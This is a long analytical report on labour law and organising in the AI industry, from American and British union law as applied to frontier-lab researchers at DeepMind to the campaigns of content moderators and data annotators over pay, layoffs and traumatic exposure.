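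The trend seems to have continued. Bureaucracy Times' *The NLRB Announced a Backlog Victory and Left Out the Dismissals* (2026), a blog post based on the Board's public dashboard, counted 8,561 dismissals in fiscal year 2026, up from 5,748 the year before. Neither source's figures distinguish weak charges from good ones that failed on procedure. According to National Law Review's *NLRB’s New Docketing Protocol Aims To Streamline Case Backlog* (2026), anyone who files a charge has, since December 2025, had two weeks to supply a timeline, documents and a list of witnesses, and most charges then wait until an investigator is free.

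Carey inherited 18,221 cases that were awaiting a decision in regional offices, and by the end of October staff had decided 10,684 of them. According to the NLRB, she told Congress in June that staff were making this progress "despite understaffing". More than 150 people left the field offices in 2025, and the agency hired eight. Law360 reported in *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office* that the agency had closed another office to save money.

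### Do scarce researchers need the law?

Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in November 2026 that these rules matter less to AI researchers than to other workers. He advised safety-minded staff to organise without seeking official recognition. Two employees acting together can have legal protection, he wrote, and a company that can't replace its researchers will negotiate whether or not the law requires it. Staff can also strike over demands unrelated to working conditions. They lose their protection against dismissal if they do, but a lab would be unlikely to fire dozens of people worth tens of millions of dollars each while the national press watched.

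He gets much of the law right. Washington Aluminum supports his claim about informal groups. He accepts that the company may replace strikers, and that a catastrophe that would harm everybody probably doesn't count as a working condition. He also makes a good point that automation threatens researchers' own jobs, because that threat gives staff a protected reason to protest about the development many of them fear most.

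He is less careful about who is protected. The researchers with the most leverage often direct other people or help to set policy, so they are the most likely to be supervisors or managers, whom a lab could lawfully fire for joining the group. One of his examples is also riskier than he suggests. He imagines staff jointly refusing to build a type of model that is harder to monitor, but the Act probably would not protect them if they refused only that task and kept drawing their salaries.

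The larger difficulty is growing a group from two members to several dozen. Alexander is surely right that a lab would hesitate to dismiss fifty leading researchers. But it would lose little by dismissing the first two organisers, and that could frighten others out of joining. In October, OpenAI fired three people whom Alexander describes as safety researchers, and he believes its accusation against them was false. Ordinary engineers need the protection more than leading researchers do, because a fast-growing lab can replace them within months.

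The law's remedy for illegal firing is weakest for workers whose skills are scarce. The employer must normally offer the worker her job back and pay the wages she lost, minus what she earned elsewhere, but the Act imposes no fines. A researcher who finds an equally well-paid job within a week may be owed almost nothing, so firing her could cost the lab little more than its lawyers' fees, even if it breaks up a campaign.

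Alexander thinks court cases over borderline strikes might not end until after AI matches human abilities, when a ruling against the strikers would be harmless. Delay also helps the employer, because a lab that unlawfully dismissed its organisers might face no final order until the models they objected to were years old.

Alexander's argument therefore works for a short, well-supported strike by people who are hard to replace, and it fits the finding that such people can win limits that cost the lab less than the strike would. He does not explain how the concession would bind the company afterwards. He hopes that an organised staff would "raise a fuss" if executives broke a promise, and this could work while staff remain hard to replace. They would need a written contract for the limit to last beyond that. An informal group might be able to get one, since the Supreme Court held in 1962 that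 federal courts can enforce some agreements with unions that do not represent a majority. Nobody has tried this with a safety limit at an AI lab. He also suggests that staff at rival labs could make deals with each other to slow research, but this raises antitrust problems as well.

### What whistleblower laws add

Whistleblower laws may help an employee who discovers a danger to the public more than the Labor Relations Act does, because their protection does not depend on whether the danger affects her own working conditions. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects only employees whose job involves assessing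 or managing the most serious safety risks, so an engineer who finds a problem outside her own work may have to rely on California's older law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

Neither law gives workers general permission to talk to newspapers. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its staff also have federal protection if they report securities fraud, which might include a false statement to investors about safety. Even a protected report can be dangerous. Alexander warns that people who complain internally and later complain outside the company are easy to identify, because the company can connect the two complaints.

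These laws protect the person who discloses a danger, but the company can continue unless another rule forbids what it is doing. One such rule is in SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. A well-placed employee could provide the evidence. But the company writes the framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

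## What could the DeepMind union campaign win under British law?

The first attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab is under way at Google DeepMind in London. British law makes employers negotiate over fewer subjects than American law does, but it protects strikers better. The campaigners mostly want to change what Google sells to armies, and Google has no duty to bargain over that.

### From petitions to a formal application

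*Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED report, traces the campaign to February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 London staff had been seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU).

The CWU and Unite, another large union, were also organising across Google's British business, over more familiar complaints. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* mentions the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, pay and the handling of grievances. The two unions took a claim over Google UK to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on recognition, which published its decisions in November 2025 as *CAC Outcome*. The claim evidently did not succeed, because Google said six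 months later that it recognised no union in Britain.

The main grievance at DeepMind was military work. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who used machine learning to route power through electricity grids, helped organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026. When Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April, she stopped work on her own by taking sick leave and holiday, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Hundreds of her colleagues had signed petitions, but one developer told The National, in *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), that managers ignored them and gave "non-answers" when staff raised the petitions at meetings.

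The CWU's members at DeepMind then voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. The Guardian dated the vote to April, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, but the union's own statement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), puts it in May. Only union members took part, so the result is little evidence of how other employees feel. Google pointed out that staff as a whole had not voted, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

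In early May the CWU and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representing at least 1,000 people attached to the London office. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists four demands: an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military, the return of the weapons pledge, an independent ethics body, and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds. *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, written by a DeepMind employee for ZNetwork, adds a fifth, assurances about redundancies caused by automation. The developer told The National that if Google ignored the demands, staff would discuss stopping work on improvements to Gemini, Google's main AI model.

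Google refused to recognise the unions on 20 May but offered to meet them through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. This started a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could agree to extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). They still disagreed in the autumn. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that managers had treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides of the question.

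On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee. On 1 December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that staff would vote soon, but gave no date.

### Winning the ballot

Before a ballot, the committee must check that at least 10 per cent of the proposed group belong to the unions and that no other independent union already bargains for any of them. It must also decide whether the group makes a sensible bargaining unit, above all whether it is compatible with effective management, according to Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers. The unions need 120 members in a group of 1,200, the figure Steinhorn gives. Ministers may later cut the threshold to as little as 2 per cent, or 24 people. Google could still dispute who belongs in the group. WIRED described it as roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused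 roles, which suggests that some of the London office may fall outside it.

Parliament made campaigns like this one easier with the Employment Rights Act 2025, which is taking effect in stages.

| Date | Main changes that affect a campaign at a lab |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2026 | Unions give 10 days' notice of a strike instead of 14, and a vote to strike lasts 12 months instead of 6. Dismissing someone for joining a lawful official strike is automatically unfair, however long the strike lasts. The automatic protection used to end after 12 weeks. |
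| April 2026 | A union wins recognition with a simple majority of votes. It used to need the support of 40 per cent of the bargaining unit as well. The maximum award for failing to consult over mass redundancies doubles to 180 days' pay. |
| 30 October 2026 | Unions gain a right to seek access to workplaces so that they can speak to staff. |
| January 2027 | Employees can claim unfair dismissal after six months instead of two years, and the cap on compensation goes. Employers will find it much harder to dismiss people for refusing worse pay, hours or leave. |

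The April change could decide the result. Steinhorn reports that the organisers hope just over half will vote, most of them in favour. If 601 of 1,200 people voted, 301 votes would be enough to win. Under the old rule, the unions would also have needed 480 votes in favour.

But the lower threshold helps only if opponents don't vote. At Rockstar, which makes the Grand Theft Auto games, a recognition ballot of about 1,544 British staff opened on the day the DeepMind unions applied. Pooran reports in *GTA developer Rockstar's UK staff vote against union recognition deal* that turnout was 93.2 per cent and 75.3 per cent of voters said no. About 355 people voted yes, far more than a union needs to obtain a ballot. With the same turnout at DeepMind, the unions would need about 560 votes to win.

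A defeat would bar the same unions from applying again for the same group for three years. That is a long time for a campaign whose members told Steinhorn they wanted to organise before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable. The process is also slow when an employer resists. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at one Apple shop in Cambridge, and the committee took more than a year to declare, in its *Recognition Decision* (2026), that the union was not entitled to recognition.

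Another union, Prospect, has taken a gentler approach. It represents about 50,000 people in science and technology, and it signed an access agreement with Google soon after the new right began. It can now contact Google's British employees online and run sessions at offices such as King's Cross, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. It had already reached a similar deal covering 5,000 staff at Meta. Google said it made the agreement to comply with the new law. Prospect can use the sessions to recruit, and with enough members it could apply for recognition, but the agreement doesn't oblige Google to negotiate about anything.

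### What Google would have to discuss

If the unions win, the committee's order will require Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. American law also requires bargaining over "other terms and conditions of employment", so British workers have less power to compel bargaining, even on matters such as a cap on traumatic footage. The CWU and Unite asked for bargaining on only those three subjects in their *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*.

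Google relies on the same limit. According to Steinhorn, it argues that the law lets staff negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. LBC, in *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*, also understood that business strategy and corporate governance were out of scope.

Google is right that nobody can force it to negotiate over these subjects, but it is free to do so. Lewis Silkin lists the allocation of work and disciplinary rules among the matters that a British collective agreement may cover. A right to refuse certain projects fits well under both headings. A ban on military customers fits less well, although Google could still promise one.

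If the two sides can't agree on how to bargain, the committee can impose a procedure, which a court will enforce as if it were a contract. A judge could therefore order Google to attend a meeting and answer a pay claim, but not to improve its offer.

Recognition also gives the union some rights to be consulted. It could appoint safety representatives to inspect the office and investigate hazards, but unlike their Swedish counterparts, they couldn't stop a task. Their job is to protect people at work, so they would have little say over whom a drone operator targets. Google would also have to give the union information it needs for bargaining, which should include pay figures. But a union recognised only to bargain over pay, hours and holidays would struggle to argue that it needed to see a defence contract.

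The law gives more support to the demand about automation. An employer that plans to make at least 100 people redundant at one site within 90 days must start consulting their representatives at least 45 days before the first dismissal takes effect. It must explain its reasons and discuss ways to avoid the redundancies. Google could still make them, but if it skipped the consultation, a tribunal could award each person almost half a year's pay.

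### What a signed agreement would be worth

Even if Google signed a collective agreement that let researchers refuse military projects and ruled out new weapons work, British courts would treat it as unenforceable between union and employer unless it was in writing and expressly stated that it was a legal contract. Few agreements meet those conditions. Lewis Silkin explains that most are binding "in honour only", and that the union's last resort after a breach is industrial action. The usual British agreement therefore fails the second test of a binding limit, which is enforcement by somebody outside management.

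Individual employees may have more success. A term of a collective agreement can become part of an employee's own contract, usually because the contract says so, and the employee can then sue over it. Courts allow this only for terms that suit individual enforcement. In Malone v British Airways (2010), cabin crew tried to enforce a collectively agreed minimum number of crew on each flight. The Court of Appeal refused, holding that the parties could not have meant to let a few individuals stop a plane from leaving, with disastrous consequences for the airline.

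The right to refuse military projects would probably pass this test, since each researcher can use it without stopping anyone else's work. The promise to take no weapons work looks more like the crew numbers in Malone. If it entered individual contracts, one engineer could ask a court to block a deal worth billions, and a judge would be reluctant to believe Google had intended that. So the clause that mainly protects staff from taking part is easier to enforce than the one that protects the people the weapons would be used against.

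When a collective agreement ends, the terms it has already added to employees' contracts normally stay there until the employees consent to a change. This protects workers better than American law, which usually lets an employer abandon a permissive term once the agreement expires. Google could get rid of the clause by dismissing researchers and offering to rehire them without it. The new Act will restrict that tactic from January 2027, but mainly for changes to pay, hours and leave, so it may not protect a right to refuse projects. Google could also leave the clause out of new recruits' contracts.

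Even an enforceable ban would come too late for some uses. Google and other companies signed Pentagon deals in the spring that give them no right to veto how the government uses their AI, according to a report in The Information cited by Engadget. A clause on future work couldn't change that. An ethics body might also struggle to find out what happens to a model on a classified network.

### Could staff strike over military contracts?

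Courts will rarely enforce the agreement itself, so a British union depends heavily on its ability to strike, which it can do without first being recognised. But strikers usually break their contracts, and an employer can sue a union for persuading them to do so. The law protects the union only if it holds a proper ballot, gives notice, and acts over a trade dispute. A trade dispute is one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. Without that protection, Google could seek an injunction to stop the strike and claim damages of up to £1 million from each of the largest unions.

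In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled in BBC v Hearn that this was not a trade dispute, because the union objected to where the pictures were going rather than to its members' terms of work. A strike to make Google cancel its contract with Israel would have the same weakness.

Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union could have asked the BBC for a contract term excusing its members from working on broadcasts to South Africa. If the BBC had refused, he thought, there might have been a trade dispute. DeepMind's staff have asked for almost the same thing by demanding a right to refuse.

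They couldn't be too confident in his suggestion. In 1982 Lord Cross warned in the House of Lords that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute just by demanding that the employer write the issue into contracts. Parliament tightened the law the same year; until then, a dispute only had to be "connected with" employment matters.

Judges have since applied the stricter wording to a union with mixed motives. In 1983 telephone engineers refused to connect a new private company, Mercury, to the national network. They said they feared for their jobs, but the Court of Appeal thought the dispute was mainly about the government's policy of opening the industry to competition and granted an injunction. DeepMind's unions have the same problem because they have publicly said they want to end military use of Google's AI, and Google's lawyers would show those statements to the judge.

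A later case, decided by the House of Lords in 2003, is more encouraging. Teachers at an English school had voted to refuse to teach a disruptive boy after the governors reversed his expulsion. The Lords held that this was a trade dispute because the teachers and the school disagreed about what work the teachers had to do. If Google ordered named researchers to adapt Gemini for a targeting system and they refused, their case would resemble the teachers'. It would be weaker if, like most staff at the lab, they worked only on the general model and objected to a customer who later licensed it.

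British law protects a research strike better than American law does. Staff who jointly refuse one part of their duties are taking action short of a strike, and the law protects them from dismissal on the same terms as full strikers if their union has balloted them on it and the dispute qualifies. The union must give the employer ten days' notice, so they can't do it secretly. Google could also refuse to accept partial work and stop all their pay, and then they could hold out no longer than ordinary strikers. Members who act without their union's authority generally lose the right to claim unfair dismissal.

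The safest ground for a strike is job security, because disputes over dismissals fall plainly within the legal definition of a trade dispute. A union could lawfully call a strike over redundancies caused by automation, provided they were the main issue and not a pretext for a strike about Gaza.

It is uncertain how much pressure a lawful strike would put on Google. Steinhorn's sources say that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years. Current and former Google employees were less hopeful, telling Nolan that layoffs across the industry and heavy spending on AI had weakened their position since 2018. Both accounts could be true of different people in the same company. A right to refuse would do Google little harm while other employees were willing to do the work, so it is the demand most likely to harm Google less than a strike would.

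### Danger to other people

Employees don't need a ballot to act in an emergency. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects them from dismissal or other punishment if they reasonably believe that a danger is serious and imminent and take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons". The protection applies from their first day at work, and compensation for such a dismissal has no upper limit.

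The law's reference to "other persons" covers people outside the workplace. In Masiak v City Restaurants (1999), a chef said he had lost his job for refusing to cook chicken he believed was unfit to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the law could protect him because the phrase includes members of the public. The American nurses who reported overheated patients had no comparable protection under the National Labor Relations Act.

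An engineer who discovers that a customer is using a model to make a pathogen and immediately cuts off the customer's access might therefore be in a strong position. So might someone who suspends a live system after seeing it mark civilians as targets. No reported case appears to have tested either example. A tribunal would consider what the employee knew, what advice and equipment she had, and whether her response was appropriate. Shutting the system down herself would be harder to defend if she could safely have called a manager with the power to act.

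Most objections at DeepMind concern danger that is less immediate. A researcher who improves Gemini this month may sincerely believe that an army will use it to kill people next year, but she would struggle to show that the danger is imminent or that her refusal would protect anybody. So would a researcher who fears that a future generation of AI will escape human control. The law also does not require the employer to stop, so Google might owe a researcher compensation for dismissing her and still keep the system running.

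### A lifelong ban on criticism

In October 2026 the campaign took up a second issue, contract clauses restricting criticism of Google. Liguori resigned and told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit over military work, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. He said he had complained formally in September without result. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no equally restrictive clause at another frontier lab.

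British law already limits such clauses. A contract term has no effect if it would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. This means disclosing information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety, among other things. The danger need not be imminent. Workers must meet stricter conditions to go to a newspaper than to tell their employer or a regulator. The protection covers information, so it doesn't clearly extend to opinions, such as a former researcher's view that Google's military work is shameful. The clause could therefore still stop campaigners from saying much of what they want to say. One employee told the Washington Post that even an unenforceable clause would intimidate people.

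Google gave way in stages. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Four days later a spokesperson said that contracts for new recruits no longer extended the ban beyond their employment. Existing contracts stayed as they were. By 1 December Google was considering amending those too, according to Steinhorn, who credits Liguori's publicity.

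The concession is the campaign's most concrete result so far, although it did not come from collective bargaining. For existing staff, it currently rests on an executive's assurance, which a successor might interpret differently. If Google amends their contracts, each researcher will have a written change that the company cannot reverse without her agreement, whether or not the unions win their ballot.

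## What have annotators and content moderators won?

Content moderators have won court rulings, compensation and, in Colombia, a collective agreement. Some annotators have won higher pay. But many of those who organised lost their jobs before they could negotiate a limit on what they had to watch.

### Kenya: suing the client

Daniel Motaung, a South African, reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, the outsourcing firm that later labelled text for OpenAI. Sama fired him in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organise, according to TIME's *Meta accused of human trafficking and union busting in Kenya*. Workers at Sama told the magazine that trauma was widespread and that pay was as low as $1.50 an hour. In 2022 Motaung sued Sama and its client Meta, Facebook's owner.

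Sama stopped moderating content in early 2023, and more than 200 people in its Nairobi office lost their jobs, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa’s gig workers*. Meta gave the work to another outsourcing firm, Majorel. About 185 former moderators then sued all three companies. They say that Meta told Majorel not to hire people from Sama, and that Majorel refused to hire them.

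In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who had worked for Meta, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and OpenAI founded the African Content Moderators Union, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta*. The union could campaign and support the lawsuits, but the members Sama had dismissed could no longer withhold their labour from Meta.

Their main victory so far is the right to take Meta to trial in Kenya. Meta argued that it could not be sued there because it had no operations in the country and did not employ the moderators. A labour court rejected this argument in April 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reported. However, the appeal judges refused to uphold an order that would have suspended the dismissals and kept the moderators on their salaries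 until the case ended. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* said Sama and Meta had disobeyed that order.

A judge in the moderators' case was due to rule on 12 February 2026 but postponed the decision, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In April, allAfrica's *Kenya* reported a ruling in the moderators' favour, but the only order it described required a Meta director to answer questions about her written evidence. The case was back in court on 19 October, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) still described the claims as allegations. More than four years after Motaung sued, the moderators apparently had no judgment on whether the companies broke the law.

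Former Meta moderators want $1.6 billion in compensation, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (very roughly $28 million).

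Kenyan annotators have their own organisation, the Data Labelers Association. Its founding president, Joan Kinyua, labelled data for eight years. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* reports that the association and the moderators' union both want fair pay, transparent contracts, psychological support and safer workplaces. In *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, Omelo and Nyarianya report that a Kenyan court has confirmed that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. The right to benefit from an agreement helps only workers whose workplace has one.

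### The United States: Google's raters

Google pays outside firms to supply raters, who judge its search results and chatbot answers. Some raters belong to the Alphabet Workers Union, which has admitted both Google employees and suppliers' workers since 2021 and campaigns without waiting for employers to recognise it.

Raters at one supplier, Appen, wanted the $15 an hour that Google required its suppliers to pay full-time staff. In January 2023 Appen raised their pay from as little as $10 to between $14 and $14.50. That May a rater, Ed Stackhouse, wrote to Congress to warn that he and his colleagues had too little time to check the answers of Google's chatbot, Bard, and that this could make Bard dangerous. About two weeks later Appen dismissed him and five other campaigners, citing business conditions, and the union challenged the dismissals. In January 2024 Google ended its contract with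 Appen, which the union said affected at least 2,000 people.

Something similar happened at GlobalLogic, another supplier, whose raters worked on Gemini and on the AI summaries in Google's search results. The raters objected to low pay, insecure contracts and tight time limits, and union membership among them grew from 18 to about 60 in early 2025. In September 2025, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 raters and that two workers had complained to the National Labor Relations Board of retaliation. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers. Under the Board's current joint-employer rule, that would probably mean Google has no duty to bargain with the raters.

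Stackhouse's letter is unusual because it concerned danger to the public as well as working conditions. The two were connected, since a rater with three minutes to check a medical answer is under strain and may miss a harmful mistake.

### TikTok's moderators in Turkey and London

Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing firm, employs about 1,500 people in Turkey, most of them as moderators, and TikTok is one of its clients. Sixty per cent of them joined the union Çağrı-İş, and the labour ministry authorised it to bargain for them. Telus's objection in court blocked the negotiations, and the company fired 15 members, according to UNI Europa's *Telus*. TBIJ's *TikTok workers sue employer over 'union-busting' firings* (2025) reported that dismissed workers sued.

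In London, TikTok employed its moderators directly. They planned to vote on 29 August 2025 on whether to join a branch of the Communication Workers Union, which is now campaigning at DeepMind. A week before the vote, TikTok announced that it would cut hundreds of jobs in their department, according to Wootton-Cane in *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*. By Christmas it had dismissed about 400 people.

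Three former employees took TikTok to an employment tribunal. Antena 3's *„Cea mai periculoasă muncă de pe internet”* reported that the company called the claim baseless and said the job cuts were part of a global reorganisation. TikTok also said that greater use of AI had reduced moderators' exposure to graphic material by 76 per cent in a year. If this figure is right, software did more to limit exposure than any union has, but many of the people it might have protected no longer had jobs. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported that the dismissed workers were still fighting the company in November 2026.

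### What a German works council can block

German employees can elect a works council, which is separate from any union and has legal powers over how the employer runs the workplace. Its powers over health protection suit moderators unusually well. According to an answer from Berlin's government, published by the city's parliament (the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin), a works council has extensive rights to decide health protection rules jointly with the employer, even where there is no specific danger. If the two sides disagree, the works council can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision on these rules binds the employer.

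A works council could therefore demand a cap on violent footage without having to show an immediate danger, which the Swedish stop-work right requires.

The council's power is much weaker when the employer wants to close the department. The company must discuss its plans with the council and try to agree on how to carry them out, but the council can only delay the closure. The conciliation board can impose a social plan, a package of severance pay and other help for people who lose their jobs.

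TikTok's moderators in Berlin have had a works council since October 2022 (Burke, 2025, *Berlin TikTok staff strike over AI replacing jobs*). In 2025 the company decided to close their department and transfer its work to AI and outside firms. About 150 of TikTok's 400 Berlin employees would lose their jobs. The service-sector union Ver.di demanded severance pay and notice periods of up to a year. In July its members held what heise online's *Berlin* described as the first strike at a social network in Germany. TikTok refused to negotiate with the union.

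Ver.di ended the dispute without a collective agreement, according to *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*, a brief summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Through the works council, moderators got a social plan that paid each person at least €17,000, rising with length of service, plus €3,000 per child and a bonus for not suing. The plan compensated them for losing their jobs but did not make the work safer.

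### Agreements that companies did sign

The most successful union campaign was in Colombia, at the French outsourcing firm Teleperformance. Journalists had found evidence of traumatic working conditions for its TikTok moderators, and the government opened an investigation in November 2022. Within weeks the company signed a global agreement with the union federation UNI Global Union. In April 2023 it signed a second one that guaranteed its 40,000 Colombian workers the right to organise and let union organisers into their workplaces, according to TBIJ's *Teleperformance signs ‘historic agreement’ allowing Colombian workers to unionise* (2023).

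The Colombian moderators have since won a collective agreement. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* presents this as a success but does not say that the agreement caps their exposure. It also reports that moderators in Portugal and Kenya are using the global agreement to organise.

In Spain, the union CCOO secured an agreement on severance pay after Telus laid off about 2,000 people in Barcelona in 2025. The layoffs followed the end of a moderation contract that Meta had there.

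American moderators won controls on their exposure to disturbing content through a lawsuit. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by current and former moderators. That averaged less than $5,000 for each of the roughly 11,000 people covered, before lawyers' fees, though those with a diagnosed illness could receive much more. Facebook also agreed to provide tools that muted videos and showed them in black and white by default, and to require its American vendors to offer weekly sessions with a mental health professional.

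Like the Bangladesh Accord, Facebook's settlement with the moderators who sued it bound the client. Facebook controlled the software and could give orders to every vendor. But the moderators had no union to inspect the workplace or renegotiate the terms, and the settlement did not protect moderators in Nairobi.

### How harmful is the work?

The most alarming evidence comes from the Kenyan lawsuit. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 former moderators and diagnosed 81 per cent with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, generally at least a year after they had left the job. They had volunteered for the assessment and were suing for damages, and some had also fled wars. The figure shows that many of the claimants were seriously ill, but it can't be used to estimate how many moderators fall ill.

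Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 moderators online using standard questionnaires. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material more often reported more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing harm to other people. This would be expected if the material causes the harm. Support from colleagues seemed to weaken the effect. But the researchers questioned people only once, so they could not tell how healthy the moderators had been before they started the job.

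UNI surveyed 206 moderators worldwide and interviewed more than 40 in six countries. Eighty-one per cent said their employer should do more to support their mental health, though this does not measure how many were ill. Complaints about mental health were half as common among those who felt adequately trained, but training may not be the reason, since employers who train people well may also treat them better in other ways.

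The samples are small. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) estimates that about 100,000 people do outsourced moderation. Selection bias is a bigger problem, because people who are suffering may be more likely to answer a union's survey, while the worst affected may have left the industry. Even so, three different methods all found a lot of distress.

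None of this evidence shows how many hours a day are safe. Vendors could find out fairly easily, because they already decide which moderator sees which video. They could randomly assign new recruits to different daily limits, all below the present level, and compare the groups' health a year later.

### The alliance's eight protocols

In April 2025 moderators from nine countries met in Nairobi to launch the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, as UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* reported. The alliance then published eight protocols that it wants technology companies to apply throughout their supply chains. They cover training, migrant workers, safety committees and the right to organise as well as these four subjects:

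| Subject | What the alliance demands |
|---|---|
| Exposure | At most one hour a day and five hours a week of the most disturbing material, blurred, in grey or in excerpts, with a right to change queue without penalty |
| Quotas | None for that material, and human review of performance scores |
| Counselling | Independent therapists during paid hours, at least one 45-minute session a month, and support for two years after the contract ends |
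| Pay | A living wage and a permanent full-time contract |

The demands depend on each other. Interviewees told UNI that bonuses for speed and output could make up half their pay, so a moderator might ignore a voluntary limit to earn enough to live on. Some platforms offer a tool that blurs images, but moderators often switched it off because they couldn't label blurred images precisely enough to meet their targets.

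UNI says the one-hour limit reflects practice in emergency services, which rotate people out of traumatic work. The limit is therefore a sensible bargaining position rather than the result of a trial.

The protocols are not binding. UNI published them as demands, and its report does not name any company that had accepted all eight. More than two years earlier, Teleperformance had agreed to respect the right to organise, which is the eighth protocol. A company that adopted the protocols as its own policy could later weaken them, as Anthropic weakened its pause commitment, so the alliance would need a signed agreement that an outside body could enforce.

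### Why a cap on exposure is hard to win

The structure of the industry makes even this modest limit difficult for moderators and annotators to win, although it would not stop the client from launching a product and employers in many countries have to bargain over health and safety.

**The client can move the contract.** In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet revealed that Sama's annotators in Nairobi had been viewing intimate recordings from Meta's smart glasses. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that one annotator, whom it calls Grace, said Meta cleared their queues of work that same night. In April Sama announced that Meta was ending a major contract and that 1,108 people would lose their jobs. Grace said the workers had heard that the newspaper report was the reason.

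A vendor that agrees to a cap may lose the client to one that has not, because clients have plenty of alternatives. Arends cites a finding by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, that nearly 500 companies collect or label data for AI. UNI reports that workers who complained or tried to organise have faced threats to move contracts abroad.

The vendor may also be unable to keep to the cap on its own. Suppose a site receives 400 hours of extreme footage a day. Fifty people on eight-hour shifts could watch all of it, but a daily limit of one hour per person would require 400. If the site has 400 moderators, most of them on milder material, it can rotate them at little cost. If it has only the fifty, it needs the client to send more work of other kinds or pay for 350 more people. The client also designs the software and sets the targets. Rosa Curling, a lawyer who has supported moderators' cases, said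 in IBA Global Insight's *You can’t outsource responsibility* that Meta's software set the moderators' entire working conditions.

**Many annotators are officially self-employed.** Someone paid by the task can refuse disturbing work, but she loses the income. Two moderators told UNI that their platform let them turn off the most disturbing material. When they did, they received few or no tasks, and the platform treated them as inactive and unpaid. A cap on disturbing work would be useful only if the platform offered enough other work or paid for the waiting time, and platforms generally have no duty to negotiate with contractors over either.

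A worker who protests may also lose her account. According to Karen in *AISW #105*, Kinyua lost one through an automated decision with only "a facade of an appeal process". In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention that sets standards for platform workers (Bursa Hakimiyet, *Platform çalışanları için küresel standartları belirleyen ILO Sözleşmesi kabul edildi*, 2026). It may eventually help, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

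Moderators often sign confidentiality agreements during their first days of training. The agreements may be justified to protect users' privacy, but UNI says they also discourage people from talking about their health and working conditions. A moderator who can't describe what she watched will struggle to persuade a journalist, a doctor or a union organiser in another country that the limit is too high.

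In Germany, Telus suspended a moderator after he testified in parliament about the work, and he returned only after his union took legal action. Grace told Arends that after the report on Meta's glasses, people at Sama looked for whoever had leaked it and warned, "if we find you, we are going to deal with you".

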